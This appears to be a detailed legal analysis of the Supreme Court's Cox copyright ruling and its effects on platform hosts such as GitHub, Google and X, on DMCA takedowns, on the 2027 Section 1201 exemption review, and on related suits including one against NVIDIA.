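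Cox must have weakened the publishers' position. In November 2025 they had a claim that had survived a motion to dismiss and a trial date little more than a year away. By July they were defending a rewritten claim with thin evidence, and record companies had abandoned a suit against Verizon. But X also gave up its antitrust suit, and with it any chance of damages from the publishers, so Cox may not be the only reason the dispute ended.

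Trauger does not appear to have ruled on whether Cox barred the publishers' claim, so her 2024 decision on the three practices still stands, though the law it applied has changed. X does not appear to have cited Cox to seek dismissal of any other copyright suit.

The dismissal with prejudice bars the publishers from bringing the same claims again, but such a dismissal does not ordinarily cover later infringement. X's users still post songs, and the publishers could sue over new posts unless they privately agreed not to. They would then need better evidence that X encouraged infringement than they had in 2026, or a judge willing to treat X's own storage and display of the videos as direct infringement.

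## Did the Court adopt the standard that GitHub had backed?

The Supreme Court reached the result GitHub wanted in Cox, but it used a different test, which in some situations protects a host more than the one GitHub had supported. On the day of the decision, GitHub told developers who keep code on its site that the Court had adopted the standard GitHub had advocated alongside Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and Pinterest. Google and X, by contrast, used the ruling to fight particular lawsuits.

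### Forks and faulty notices

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had over 150 million developers and 518 million projects in September 2025. Each project sits in a repository, which holds its files and a record of every change to them. Much of the code is open source, meaning that anyone may use, change and share it under the terms of its license.

Programmers often copy someone else's repository into their own account to fix a bug and offer the fix back, or to take the project in a new direction. These copies are called forks. If the original contains stolen code, its forks usually do too, and the people who made them may not know.

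This is why GitHub objected in its September 2025 post to "three strikes" policies, under which a platform automatically blocks an account after repeated notices. Suppose a volunteer maintains a library for formatting dates, which thousands of other programs download whenever someone builds them. She has also forked three popular projects that later receive takedown notices. If GitHub closed her account, the library would disappear even though nobody had complained about it, and those programs might stop building, whereas removing a song from X doesn't affect other people's songs.

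GitHub also said that it received thousands of automated, incomplete or inaccurate notices. Notices about code are easy to get wrong. GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes a company that finds its own code in a stranger's repository but has licensed that code to several partners, so it has to check those agreements before it complains. A program that searches for matching text cannot check them. GitHub argued that if awareness alone made platforms liable, they would remove too much in response to flawed notices.

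That argument is sound, though GitHub was in less danger than Cox. Cox had already lost the safe harbor, which a host keeps if it follows the takedown procedure. A mistaken notice also creates no liability if nobody has infringed. GitHub's risk came from doubtful cases, where it had to guess whether a notice was right. Wrongly removing a repository would mostly harm the developer, but wrongly leaving one up could make GitHub liable for up to $150,000 per work.

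### From notice to takedown

GitHub handles an ordinary copyright complaint as follows:

1. The copyright owner checks that the use is neither licensed nor fair use, then sends a notice. GitHub checks only whether the notice meets the DMCA's minimum requirements. It publishes a redacted copy and sends the user a link.
2. If the notice covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If it covers only some of the files, GitHub gives the user about one business day to change or delete them, because it cannot disable single files.
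3. If the user does nothing, GitHub disables the whole repository. A user who missed the deadline can ask for one more day. If the user makes changes, the owner can renew the complaint, and GitHub treats two weeks of silence as a withdrawal.
4. The user can send a counter notice disputing the claim. GitHub then restores the material unless the owner sues the user and tells GitHub within 10 to 14 days.

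GitHub announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) that copyright owners would have to investigate and report each fork explicitly, since a fork can differ a great deal from its parent. The guide now makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. An owner can swear that, based on a representative number of forks, all or most of them infringe as much as the parent. GitHub may then disable the entire network, so a single notice can take down thousands of repositories.

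In the guide's only sentence on repeat infringers, GitHub says it will close their accounts "in appropriate circumstances and in its sole discretion," with no set number of strikes. In its September post, it said it reviews each case individually before blocking an account.

### What the technology companies asked for

The *Brief of Google LLC, Amazon.com, Inc., Microsoft Corporation, Mozilla Corporation, and Pinterest* (2025), an amicus brief supporting Cox, presented GitHub's concerns to the justices. GitHub took part through Microsoft and did not sign separately.

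The companies asked the Court to require proof of "conscious, culpable conduct" by the alleged contributory infringer. Toward the end of the argument, they said liability should fall on people whose conduct "substantially assists a direct infringer." GitHub quoted the rule to developers as "conscious, culpable conduct that substantially assists the infringement," which is worded slightly differently but means the same thing.

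The companies took the rule from *Taamneh*, the 2023 terrorism case. They reasoned that contributory infringement comes from the common law and that the Fourth Circuit had called it equivalent to aiding and abetting. They argued that it should therefore require what *Taamneh* required, conscious and culpable participation in a wrong to help it succeed, and that failing to stop the wrong should not be enough. They also cited *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, a 2025 decision in which the Court held that a gun maker does not aid and abet crime merely because it knows that some criminals exploit its products, even if it could do more to prevent that.

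They also asked the Court to reject the Ninth Circuit's 2007 test, which made a host liable for not taking "simple measures" against infringing material it knew about. This was probably the most valuable request for GitHub, which is based in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, and can easily disable a repository. Thomas's opinion is incompatible with that test. He wrote that liability cannot rest only on "knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it," according to FindLaw's text of the opinion.

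Ochoa later argued against Thomas that a rule for selling a machine does not obviously suit a continuing service. The companies had already addressed this objection in a footnote, saying that *Taamneh* applied the same common-law principles to a social media platform, which is also a continuing service. Their answer depends on treating contributory infringement as a form of aiding and abetting, which the majority did not do.

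The brief's second half concerned damages. The companies wanted the fivefold increase for willful infringement to apply only to a defendant who knew its own conduct was unlawful. Many lower courts also accept recklessness, including the appeals court that reviews Judge Rochon's rulings. The justices did not need to settle this because they cleared Cox of liability, so Google still faces the recklessness standard if it loses at trial.

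GitHub later told developers that it and other developer platforms had "served as key examples" in the brief, which somewhat overstates their role. The companies introduced GitHub as one of Microsoft's products, named it alongside YouTube and Pinterest as a widely used service, and credited users of platforms like it with building much of the world's open source software. They cited estimates that this software would cost $8.8 trillion to replace and that 97 percent of modern software projects use it. But their list of ten kinds of online business that copyright owners had sued included no code hosts, and their evidence about bad notices came from other platforms. For instance, an agent for Columbia Pictures had sent notices against videos on Vimeo, including the short film that inspired the studio's movie *Pixels*, only because their titles contained the word "pixels."

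### A repository of pirated software

Suppose a user of a code host uploads a pirated copy of a commercial drawing program. The program's owner sends a valid notice naming the repository. An employee reads the notice and confirms the copy is pirated but leaves it up, and thousands more people download it. The host has never promoted piracy, and nearly everything else on its site is lawful. The owner sues the host for contributory infringement.

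The owner would have a very strong case under the rule the Fourth Circuit had applied to Cox, because the host kept supplying its service to someone it knew was infringing. The simple measures test would lead to the same result.

Under Justice Thomas's test, the host wins because it did not encourage anyone to infringe and a code-sharing site has many lawful uses. To win, the copyright owner would have to persuade a judge to treat the single repository as a service in itself, as the textbook publishers want Judge Rochon to do with individual ads.

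The host should also win under the companies' rule, because they insisted on "a stark difference" between blameworthy actors and those who merely fail to act against misconduct they know about. The owner could answer that the host acts each time it sends out the file for download. But the platforms in *Taamneh* also kept carrying the terrorist group's material, and the Court treated that as a failure to act.

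The outcome is harder to predict under Justice Sotomayor's approach, because both the owner and the host would have serious arguments. In her view, Cox was not liable because it could not be sure who was infringing. The host, however, knows which account posted the program and can be practically certain of more downloads. As an example of inferring intent from such certainty, she described someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it. The host could respond that she also quoted *Smith & Wesson* for the point that routine activity which occasionally assists a crime is unlikely to count as aiding and abetting.

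So far the companies' rule and the majority's lead to the same result, but the results differ if the host helps without encouraging anyone. For example, its managers might like the idea of people getting the drawing program for free. If heavy traffic made the downloads fail, they might move the repository to a faster server so that the downloads succeeded, and tell nobody.

Those managers knowingly gave the infringement substantial help because they wanted it to succeed. That fits the companies' and Sotomayor's descriptions of a culpable actor, but not Thomas's definition of inducement, which requires active encouragement. The managers did commit a specific act, but the users did not know about it, so it could not have encouraged them. The site as a whole still has lawful uses. A judge who disliked this outcome might stretch the word "encourage," but the test, read literally, favors the host.

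| What the host does | Companies' rule | Majority's test | Sotomayor's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the repository up after a valid notice | Host wins | Host wins | Uncertain |
| Secretly speeds up the downloads because it wants them to succeed | Owner probably wins | Host probably wins | Owner probably wins |
| Advertises the repository as a way to get the program for free | Owner wins | Owner wins | Owner wins |

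The table covers only contributory infringement. In any of the three situations the owner could also try a claim of direct or vicarious infringement.

### Who can claim the ruling

Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* reported as fact that the standard the Court endorsed "is the same one advocated in an industry amicus brief." GitHub similarly said on March 25 that the Court had adopted a standard under which liability requires "conscious, culpable conduct, not mere awareness."

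GitHub's description is right about awareness, which is the part that matters for most hosts. The rest describes Sotomayor's opinion better than Thomas's. Like the companies, she started from aiding and abetting and relied on *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. Thomas left out aiding and abetting, the doctrine on which the companies had built their rule. GitHub's side therefore won more on contributory infringement than it had asked for, and more than GitHub's description suggests.

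GitHub's reading has some support, because both of Thomas's grounds for liability appear in the brief. The companies accepted that a service useful only for infringement could be culpable in itself, and they quoted *Grokster* for the rule that one infringes contributorily by "intentionally inducing or encouraging" infringement. If by "culpable conduct" they meant only those two things, their standard was nearly the same as the Court's. But then they would have had little need for *Taamneh* or for the phrase about substantial assistance, which covers more than encouragement.

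Mayer Brown, the law firm that wrote the brief, was more careful. Its *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), published on the day of the ruling, described the holding as limiting contributory liability to inducement or a service tailored to infringement. It mentioned the brief but did not say that the Court had adopted the brief's standard.

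Other groups that filed briefs compared the ruling with their own proposals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged the Court to look to patent law. In *Supreme Court Agrees With EFF*, Gedlu (2026) wrote that the majority's framework closely tracks the group's proposal. That claim is easier to defend, because Thomas said his two grounds track patent law. The American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA), which had wanted to keep material contribution, wrote in *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) that Sotomayor's opinion, not the majority's, reflected its position.

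Help Net Security made a bigger mistake when it wrote that the theory the Court rejected would have made platforms liable "without any knowledge of or participation in the infringing activity." The music companies' theory against Cox depended on knowledge. Vicarious infringement does not require knowledge, and the Court did not change it. A developer who relied on the article could conclude that a platform loses its protection once it learns of an infringing file, and could also overlook vicarious infringement claims, which are still available.

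### GitHub's message to developers

GitHub returned to the subject on April 15, 2026, in *Developer policy update*, a post by Margaret Tucker, its senior developer policy manager. Tucker wrote that the Court's opinion "reinforced" that services are not automatically liable for users' infringement "without evidence of intent to encourage or materially contribute to infringement." She said this clearer standard makes it easier for intermediaries to operate at scale, and that the legal certainty helps developers by keeping neutral infrastructure like GitHub available.

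The phrase "materially contribute" comes from *Gershwin*, the 1971 case behind the old test, not from the majority opinion. Ochoa thinks the majority seemingly rejected the rule that knowledge plus material contribution is enough. Tucker's version differs from that rule because she wrote of *intent* to contribute, which is much harder to prove than knowledge. Her version is close to the companies' rule and to Sotomayor's. The managers who secretly moved the pirated program to a faster server intended to contribute materially to infringement, so they would be liable under GitHub's account of the law but probably not under Thomas's.

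This makes no practical difference for most of GitHub's users. The ruling concerns service providers, and a developer who uploads or forks stolen code still infringes directly. But Thomas's test also applies to developers who run their own services, such as a site that distributes software packages or a file-sharing program. If they relied on GitHub's wording, they would be somewhat more cautious than the law requires. That caution is fairly safe, especially while lower courts are still working out what counts as encouragement.

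Tucker announced no change to how GitHub handles takedown notices, and GitHub does not seem to have made one in the following months. Its guide read the same in late July 2026 as in May 2025, including the statement that "it is important for GitHub to maintain its DMCA safe-harbor status."

TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* did not predict a fundamental change either, but suggested that the ruling gives GitHub more room to side with developers. That is true in principle, because GitHub could ignore a formally valid notice with less fear of a contributory infringement claim if it thought a developer's use of some code was fair. But it would lose the safe harbor for that material, which also protects it against other claims. It would also have to change its procedure, because it currently leaves the merits of ordinary copyright complaints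 to the owner and the user.

### The takedown figures for 2025

Tucker also announced in the post that GitHub processed 2,661 takedown notices in 2025 and took down 47,228 repositories, 51.6 percent more than in 2024. GitHub took down nearly half of those repositories in August (12,030) and November (11,357).

| Year | Notices processed | Repositories taken down | Repositories per notice |
|---|---|---|---|
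| 2023 | Just over 2,000 | 20,517 | About 10 |
| 2024 | 2,023 | 31,151 | About 15 |
| 2025 | 2,661 | 47,228 | About 18 |

The 2024 figures come from GitHub's *Transparency Center*, and those for 2023 from TorrentFreak (2024). The number of repositories also rose by about half between 2023 and 2024, while the number of notices barely changed. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year* attributes that rise to a handful of complaints against projects with many forks. The site gives a similar explanation for the peaks in August and November 2025.

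GitHub's rule for large fork networks makes this explanation likely, and there are earlier examples. After the piracy site RARBG closed in 2023, archivists posted its collection of download links on GitHub and others copied it. GitHub later removed most of the copies in response to a single request. GitHub also reported that requests from fewer than twenty senders accounted for more than 90 percent of the repositories it took down in 2015.

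Excluding August and November, GitHub took down about 2,400 repositories a month in 2025, slightly fewer than the monthly average in 2024. The 51.6 percent rise is therefore poor evidence that piracy on GitHub grew by half, or that copyright owners in general became more aggressive. The number of notices, which rose by about a third, is a better sign of how often owners complained. Even the record total is fewer than one in 10,000 of the 518 million projects on the site.

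These figures cannot show the effect of the Cox decision, because they cover a year that ended almost three months before the ruling. They give a baseline for 2026, but comparing the totals would not reveal much. If GitHub takes down 20,000 repositories in 2026, the drop might mean only that nobody complained about a project with thousands of forks. Takedowns could also rise even if the ruling had an effect, since copyright owners decide how many notices to send.

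More useful figures would show how often GitHub refuses a valid notice, how long it takes to act on one, and how many repeat infringers keep their accounts. Cox gave hosts more freedom in these decisions. The closest published figures are for 2024, when users contested or owners retracted just 41 notices, which kept 103 repositories online. Those figures measure what users and owners did, so they don't show whether GitHub itself became more willing to refuse notices.

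## What is the 2027 DMCA review that GitHub described to developers?

The 2027 DMCA review is a US Copyright Office proceeding to decide when people may legally bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works. In its April 15 post, GitHub explained the Cox ruling to developers and asked what they wanted from the review. The review concerns Section 1201, which Congress passed in 1998 in the same Act as the safe harbors. Section 1201 can make developers liable even when nobody has infringed a copyright, and Cox gives them little help against that liability.

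### Two bans and a few exceptions

Under Section 1201, nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, 2002). Such measures include the encryption on a DVD and the software lock that keeps a tractor's owner out of its engine controls. Circumventing a lock means decrypting it, removing it or otherwise getting around it without the copyright owner's permission. The ban took effect on October 28, 2000.

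A separate ban covers making or supplying tools for bypassing locks. It applies to a tool if its maker designed it mainly to bypass a lock, if it has little other commercial purpose, or if its seller markets it for that use. The ban also covers tools for bypassing locks that prevent copying rather than access.

Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into the statute, including ones for encryption research, some decisions by nonprofit libraries about what to buy, and reverse engineering to make one program work with another. The exception for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, so it does little for an outsider who suspects that a company's product is unsafe. Some of the exceptions, including the one for reverse engineering, also let people make the tools they need.

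The law firm guide *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) explains that bypassing a digital lock and infringing a copyright are separate legal questions. A researcher who buys an internet-connected door lock and decrypts its software to look for flaws could be liable for the decryption, even though her copying may well be fair use. Courts disagree about whether the bypassing must be connected to infringement. The Federal Circuit required some connection in a 2004 case about garage door openers, but the Ninth Circuit, where GitHub is based, rejected that requirement in 2010.

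Statutory damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing or each tool supplied. That is far less than the $150,000 per work at stake in Cox, but the total could be large for a popular program if a court counted every download. Bypassing a lock willfully and for profit is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offense.

### Does Cox reach Section 1201?

Contributory infringement is liability for someone else's infringement, while Section 1201 makes people liable for bypassing technical protections themselves or supplying tools to do it. Justice Thomas refused to extend contributory liability partly because Congress had not written it into the Copyright Act. That reasoning does not help someone accused of supplying a banned tool, because Congress wrote that ban into Section 1201.

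Both tests depend partly on how a product is marketed and what other uses it has, but Section 1201 also depends on what the maker mainly designed it to do. For example, a developer whose program saves online videos and has many lawful uses would probably be safe from a contributory infringement claim after Cox, as long as she did not encourage piracy. She could still lose under Section 1201 if she had designed the program mainly to defeat a video site's lock.

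A host's position is less certain. A copyright owner might argue that a site like GitHub directly violates Section 1201 because it "provides" a tool when it sends the file to a visitor. If the owner argued only that the site had helped a user supply the tool, the site could use Thomas's reasoning to reply that Section 1201 does not mention helpers. The safe harbor may not apply in either case, because its text refers to liability for copyright infringement.

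### How the review works

Every three years, people whom the ban on bypassing hurts can ask for temporary exemptions. They must show that it interferes with lawful uses of a particular class of works, or probably will within three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current cycle, sets out the procedure:

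1. People file petitions. To renew an existing exemption, they need only a paragraph or two and a signed declaration that nothing important has changed. For a new one, they describe in plain terms what they want to do and what prevents it.
2. Opponents can object to a renewal, but they need evidence of new facts or new law that makes the earlier record unreliable. Speculation is not enough.
3. The Office announces which exemptions it expects to renew and sorts the new proposals into classes. If a renewal has drawn serious opposition, its supporters have to make their case again.
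4. Supporters submit their full arguments and evidence, opponents respond, and supporters reply. Nobody may introduce new evidence in the last round.
5. The Office holds online hearings on points that remain unclear. It may send written questions afterwards, and participants can ask for meetings.
6. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults a Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and makes a recommendation. The Librarian of Congress then issues the final rule.

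The officials have to weigh, among other factors, how the locks affect research, teaching and criticism against how bypassing them affects the market for the works. In its letter on the 2024 cycle, NTIA (2024) complained that companies often use locks for purposes unrelated to copyright, such as hindering outside repair or resisting research into flaws in their software.

Each exemption lasts three years. The Librarian granted two in the first review, and the Register recommended more than two dozen in 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2024). Renewal is now fairly easy when nobody objects. In August 2026, Michael Weinberg, who directs a law and technology center at New York University, asked to renew an exemption that lets owners of 3D printers bypass locks that block other companies' printing materials. He reports in *Keep 3D Printers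 Unlocked* (2026) that nobody opposed the request and that the Office intends to renew the exemption.

The most serious limit for developers is that the Office can grant exemptions only from the ban on bypassing, not from the ban on supplying tools. Someone who is allowed to unlock a device may therefore find that nobody can lawfully sell her the software to do it, unless a permanent exception applies. Even writing a script for her own use carries some risk, because the ban on tools includes the word "manufacture." But the phrase "or otherwise traffic in" comes after it, which suggests that Congress was mainly thinking of people who distribute tools.

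An exemption also gives no protection against other laws. In 2021, GitHub filed comments supporting a broad safe harbor for good-faith security research. At the time, researchers who broke any other law lost the exemption for such work, which could make them liable under Section 1201 as well. The Librarian removed that condition in October 2021, but the rule still includes a warning that researchers may be liable under other laws, such as the federal law against computer hacking.

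### The petition on generative AI

In the 2024 cycle, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on generative AI. It was one of seven proposals for new or expanded exemptions that the Copyright Office put out for comment, and it would have let researchers get into AI models to look for bias, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Starts Rulemaking on New AI, Repair Exemptions* (2023). Supporters, including HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find security flaws, the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, and a group of academic researchers, wanted it to also cover research on security and on other harmful behavior. The Justice Department's computer crime section also wrote in favor of protecting this kind of research.

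The supporters had trouble explaining what lock they needed to break. At a hearing on April 17, 2024, recorded in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), an official asked which copyrighted works they had in mind ("Is it the system, prompt, or something else?") and what kinds of locks protected them. The other participants included a lawyer for the DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses the encryption on DVDs and had an interest in keeping any exemption from reaching films.

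Supporters gave a more specific answer in August. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) listed filters that block certain prompts, limits on how often an account can use a model, and restrictions on a model's output. It said researchers met these barriers in practice and the lack of an exemption was harming their work.

Section 1201 fits some of these barriers better than others. A login page controls access to an AI company's software much as the lock on a DVD controls access to a film. With a prompt filter, the user already has access to the service, and the filter only refuses some requests. The text it blocks may not be copyrighted, since no human wrote it. Researchers need an exemption for getting past a filter only if doing so is circumvention, so the supporters had to argue that their own methods were probably illegal.

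The Office rejected the proposal in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. Register Shira Perlmutter accepted that the research mattered, but concluded that an exemption would not help because the researchers' difficulties came from AI companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. In her recommendation, she also wrote that several petitions raised questions about new technology that were beyond the Librarian's authority, and that Congress or other agencies might address them.

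Perlmutter was largely right about what an exemption could do. Suppose a researcher tests whether a company's chatbot gives worse medical advice to some groups of patients, and the company closes her account for sending too many unusual prompts. An exemption would not require the company to reopen it. But Perlmutter gave less weight to the fear of a lawsuit. A researcher who can cope with losing an account may still drop a project if a company's lawyers mention Section 1201, and an exemption would have removed that threat.

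Without it, researchers can still send a model ordinary prompts, study models that they can download and run without bypassing a lock, or ask a company for permission. The existing exemption for security research covers only devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired and computers whose owner or operator has agreed to the research. A commercial chatbot usually runs on its provider's computers, so the researcher would still need permission. It is also unclear whether biased answers count as a security flaw.

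GitHub's post mentioned another petition from the 2024 cycle, by Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that represents authors who want their work to be widely read. The petition led to broader exemptions for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large collections of books or films. University researchers may bypass locks to build such a collection if they obtained the copies legally and keep them secure. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) discusses the use of AI tools in this research and access for researchers from outside the university that built the collection. These exemptions don't help people who want to study a company's AI.

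### Where the 2027 review stands

GitHub asked for developers' views about eight weeks before the review opened. As of December 5, 2026, the first round of comments is about to close:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 9, 2026 | The Office opened the review |
| August 24, 2026 | Deadline for all petitions |
| September 28, 2026 | Deadline for comments on renewals |
| October 28, 2026 | The Office announced its plans for renewals and the new classes |
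| December 7, 2026 | Deadline for supporters' comments and evidence |
| February 22, 2027 | Deadline for opponents' comments |
| March 22, 2027 | Deadline for replies |
| Spring 2027 | Hearings |
| October 2027 | Renewed exemptions begin another three years |

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office received 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one. Gayed (2026) reports in an article for investors, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, that the exemptions the Register expects to keep include those for security research and for text and data mining.

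The exemption in doubt lets hospitals and independent technicians bypass locks to repair medical devices. Manufacturers challenged it in court, but on September 1 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of their case. Their trade group, AdvaMed, had more success at the Copyright Office. It submitted sworn statements in which executives said that manufacturers license diagnostic software separately from the software that runs the device and protect the two with different locks. The Office thought this might make the earlier record unreliable. The exemption has not ended, but its supporters now have to prove their case again. Opponents of the security research exemption could try the same approach in a later cycle if they had comparable evidence about how companies sell or protect their software.

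The Office also received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, which it grouped with the disputed medical exemption into ten classes. The classes Gayed names include captioning, disc playback, video games, repair, and disabling the software that smart TVs use to identify what people are watching. None of these is about research on AI models, but he does not name all ten, so it is unclear whether anyone has revived the 2024 proposal.

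The clearest statement about AI so far concerns training data. Gayed reports that when the Association of American Publishers raised the subject in its comments on the exemptions for text and data mining, the Office replied that researchers who qualify may bypass locks to compile data for training an AI model. This helps university laboratories, but not commercial AI companies or independent developers. It also leaves open whether the training itself infringes copyright.

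In its April post, GitHub listed inspecting AI models, safety research and interoperability as areas where new problems with Section 1201 were appearing. It does not appear to have published the responses it received. Developers who have thought of a new exemption since August 24 are probably too late to propose it, because the Office accepts late petitions only for good cause. They would have to wait for the next review, whose exemptions would normally begin in October 2030. Developers can still comment on the ten classes, either in up to 5,000 characters or in a full submission of up to 25 pages plus evidence.

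### How a claim reaches a repository

Even broad exemptions would not settle many of GitHub's own disputes over Section 1201, because those disputes often concern tools that developers have published. The best-known example involves youtube-dl, an open source program that downloads videos from YouTube and many other sites. On October 23, 2020, the RIAA, the record industry group whose members had sued Cox two years earlier, asked GitHub to remove the program and some of its forks.

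The RIAA complained mainly that the program got around what it called YouTube's "rolling cipher," a calculation a browser has to perform before it can fetch the video file. The repository contained no music, but its code included tests that used songs by Taylor Swift and other artists, which the RIAA cited as evidence of the program's purpose.

GitHub took the repository down. The Electronic Frontier Foundation then wrote to GitHub on behalf of the program's maintainers. It explained that YouTube sends the instructions for the calculation to every visitor and that youtube-dl follows them as a browser does, so the program did not bypass any technical protection. The maintainers replaced the tests that had used the songs, and GitHub restored the repository on November 16.

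The explanation is sensible, but it has not persuaded everyone. Yout, a website that also saves YouTube videos, sued for a ruling that its service was lawful, and a federal judge in Connecticut dismissed the suit in 2022. He was not convinced that YouTube's system was too weak to count as an access control. Yout appealed. The original youtube-dl project is still on GitHub, although TorrentFreak notes that similar complaints brought down its separate website.

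An exemption would not have resolved the RIAA's complaint about youtube-dl. For example, the Librarian has allowed documentary filmmakers to bypass some locks to use short excerpts from films, but such a rule doesn't protect the developer of the program they use. Youtube-dl's many lawful uses would count heavily in its favor under Cox, but they don't settle whether its developers designed it mainly to bypass a lock.

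Since the dispute, GitHub has had lawyers and engineers review each circumvention claim more closely than it reviews ordinary copyright notices. If they cannot tell whether the claim is valid, GitHub leaves the code up. If the claim looks sound, GitHub gives the developer a chance to respond or change the code before taking it down. It also set up a $1 million fund to help developers defend themselves.

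These reviews have become much more common. By TorrentFreak's count, GitHub received 63 circumvention claims in 2020 and a record 645 in 2025, up 41 percent from 2024. Part of the rise since 2020 is due to a new form that GitHub introduced in 2022, which asks everyone who sends a takedown notice whether it involves circumvention. Many more people said yes once they were asked. The form cannot easily explain the increase from 2024 to 2025, because the question was already on it.

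GitHub attributed the 2025 record to "a few very large takedowns," which it did not identify. If the 645 claims are separate notices, a few large takedowns could not account for nearly 200 additional claims, because a notice against a project with thousands of forks is still only one claim. They could explain a jump in the number of repositories that GitHub removed. GitHub also has not said how many of the 645 claims its reviewers accepted, which would be a better measure of how often it removes developers' code under Section 1201.

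## How have judges ruled when other defendants cited Cox?

Google and X each argued that Cox had ended a copyright claim, but neither Judge Rochon nor Judge Trauger appears to have ruled on the argument. Between March and October 2026, other federal trial judges decided similar questions when they ruled on motions by Amazon, eBay, Meta, NVIDIA, Tesla and X, and by Google in two other suits. None of these decisions binds Rochon, and in most of them the judges assessed only the copyright owners' allegations, not the evidence.

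### Copied T-shirts in Ohio

Weekend Warrior Clothing, which sells T-shirts with patriotic and humorous designs, brought the suit most like the textbook case. It sued Google in September 2025 over Shopping ads for copies of its shirts, after sending Google many takedown notices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apparel Brand Accuses Google of Infringing Design Copyrights* (2025). It also sued Amazon over Merch on Demand, a service that prints sellers' uploaded designs on shirts as customers order them.

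On October 14, 2026, the judge handling both suits threw out the claims that Google had advertised infringing shirts but let Weekend Warrior pursue Amazon, Law360 reported. Amazon is going to trial on the claims that survived summary judgment, which are for direct and vicarious infringement, according to McDermott (2026), in *Judge Says Amazon Must Face Direct and Vicarious Copyright Claims*.

Neither of those claims is for contributory infringement, so Cox is not why they survived. A more likely reason is Amazon's role in making and selling the shirts. Printing a copyrighted design on a shirt is itself copying. Amazon also runs the production and earns money when a shirt sells, which fits the two elements of vicarious infringement. Google would have a similar problem if it printed the textbooks.

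It is less clear whether Cox explains Google's win. A contributory claim based on ignored notices would probably fail under Cox. But Weekend Warrior accused Google of infringing by "displaying and advertising" the products, which sounds at least partly like direct infringement. Weekend Warrior had a better argument for direct infringement than the textbook publishers would, because an ad for a copied T-shirt can show the whole copyrighted design, while an ad for a pirated textbook shows only the cover. If the judge rejected that argument, he relied on law that predates Cox.

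The ground for any dismissal matters a great deal to Google. If the court held that a company does not induce infringement by knowingly running Shopping ads, it would be accepting the argument Google made to Rochon, on very similar facts. A dismissal on any other ground would give her little guidance.

### NVIDIA's download scripts

The chipmaker NVIDIA cited Cox within two days of the decision, and Judge Jon Tigar in the Northern District of California asked for briefs on the ruling's effect, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta, NVIDIA already cite Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications* (2026). Three authors had sued NVIDIA for direct infringement, accusing it of training AI models on pirated copies of their books. They also sued for contributory infringement over what NVIDIA had given its customers.

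NVIDIA's NeMo Megatron Framework is a toolkit for building language models. The authors alleged that it came with short programs, or scripts, that automatically downloaded and prepared a collection of training text called The Pile. One part of The Pile contained about 196,640 books, including the authors' own.

In its brief, NVIDIA (2026) argued that the authors had not alleged any advertising or other encouragement, and that the framework was a general-purpose platform with many legitimate uses. Google says much the same about Shopping. Tigar rejected both arguments on May 5, 2026, and Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) summarizes his reasons:

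- On inducement, he held that NVIDIA had plausibly encouraged infringement by writing and distributing code to download and extract the copyrighted files. Advertising is one example of an inducing act, and a plaintiff can rely on others.
- On tailoring, he examined the scripts instead of the whole framework. According to the authors, the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement.

He also found that NVIDIA plausibly knew what the scripts would fetch, since it had trained its own models on The Pile. But he dismissed the vicarious claim, with permission to amend it, because NVIDIA controlled its tools but not what customers did with the books. Rochon had dismissed the vicarious claim against Google for a similar reason.

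The judge decided only that the authors had plausibly alleged that the scripts had no purpose other than infringement, and NVIDIA can still try to disprove this. A headline in a Copyhype (2026) roundup overstated the decision as a ruling that the scripts "have no other purpose."

Tigar's decision helps the textbook publishers, who want Rochon to examine the individual ads instead of the Shopping platform. He did not let NVIDIA defend one part of its product by pointing to the lawful uses of the rest. But a single ad is more like one subscriber's download in Cox than like NVIDIA's scripts. NVIDIA wrote the scripts and supplied them to customers, and they fetch the same collection every time. Google's software builds ads for any product, and each ad comes from one use of it.

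A judge could sensibly follow Tigar by examining the smallest part of a product that the company designed and offered for a distinct purpose. That would rule out treating each ad as a service. The publishers might still be able to isolate ads for standalone ebooks if they could show that Google treated those ads as a distinct service even though it banned them.

Even this approach would not settle every dispute about what to examine. The Pile contains material besides the books, and NVIDIA said it had trained one of its models only on that material. A customer might want to do the same, so NVIDIA could argue that the scripts themselves have a lawful use. The authors would have to answer that only the books count.

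Tigar's conclusion on inducement is easier to question, because the tailoring ground adds very little if supplying a tool for infringement is itself active encouragement. A stronger reason for the result is that NVIDIA allegedly chose the collection and wrote instructions for getting it, much like giving customers directions to a pirate site. The textbook publishers can make a comparable argument because each Shopping ad links to the seller's page, but they must still answer Google's point that its software does this for every merchant.

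### Music tools on Facebook and Instagram

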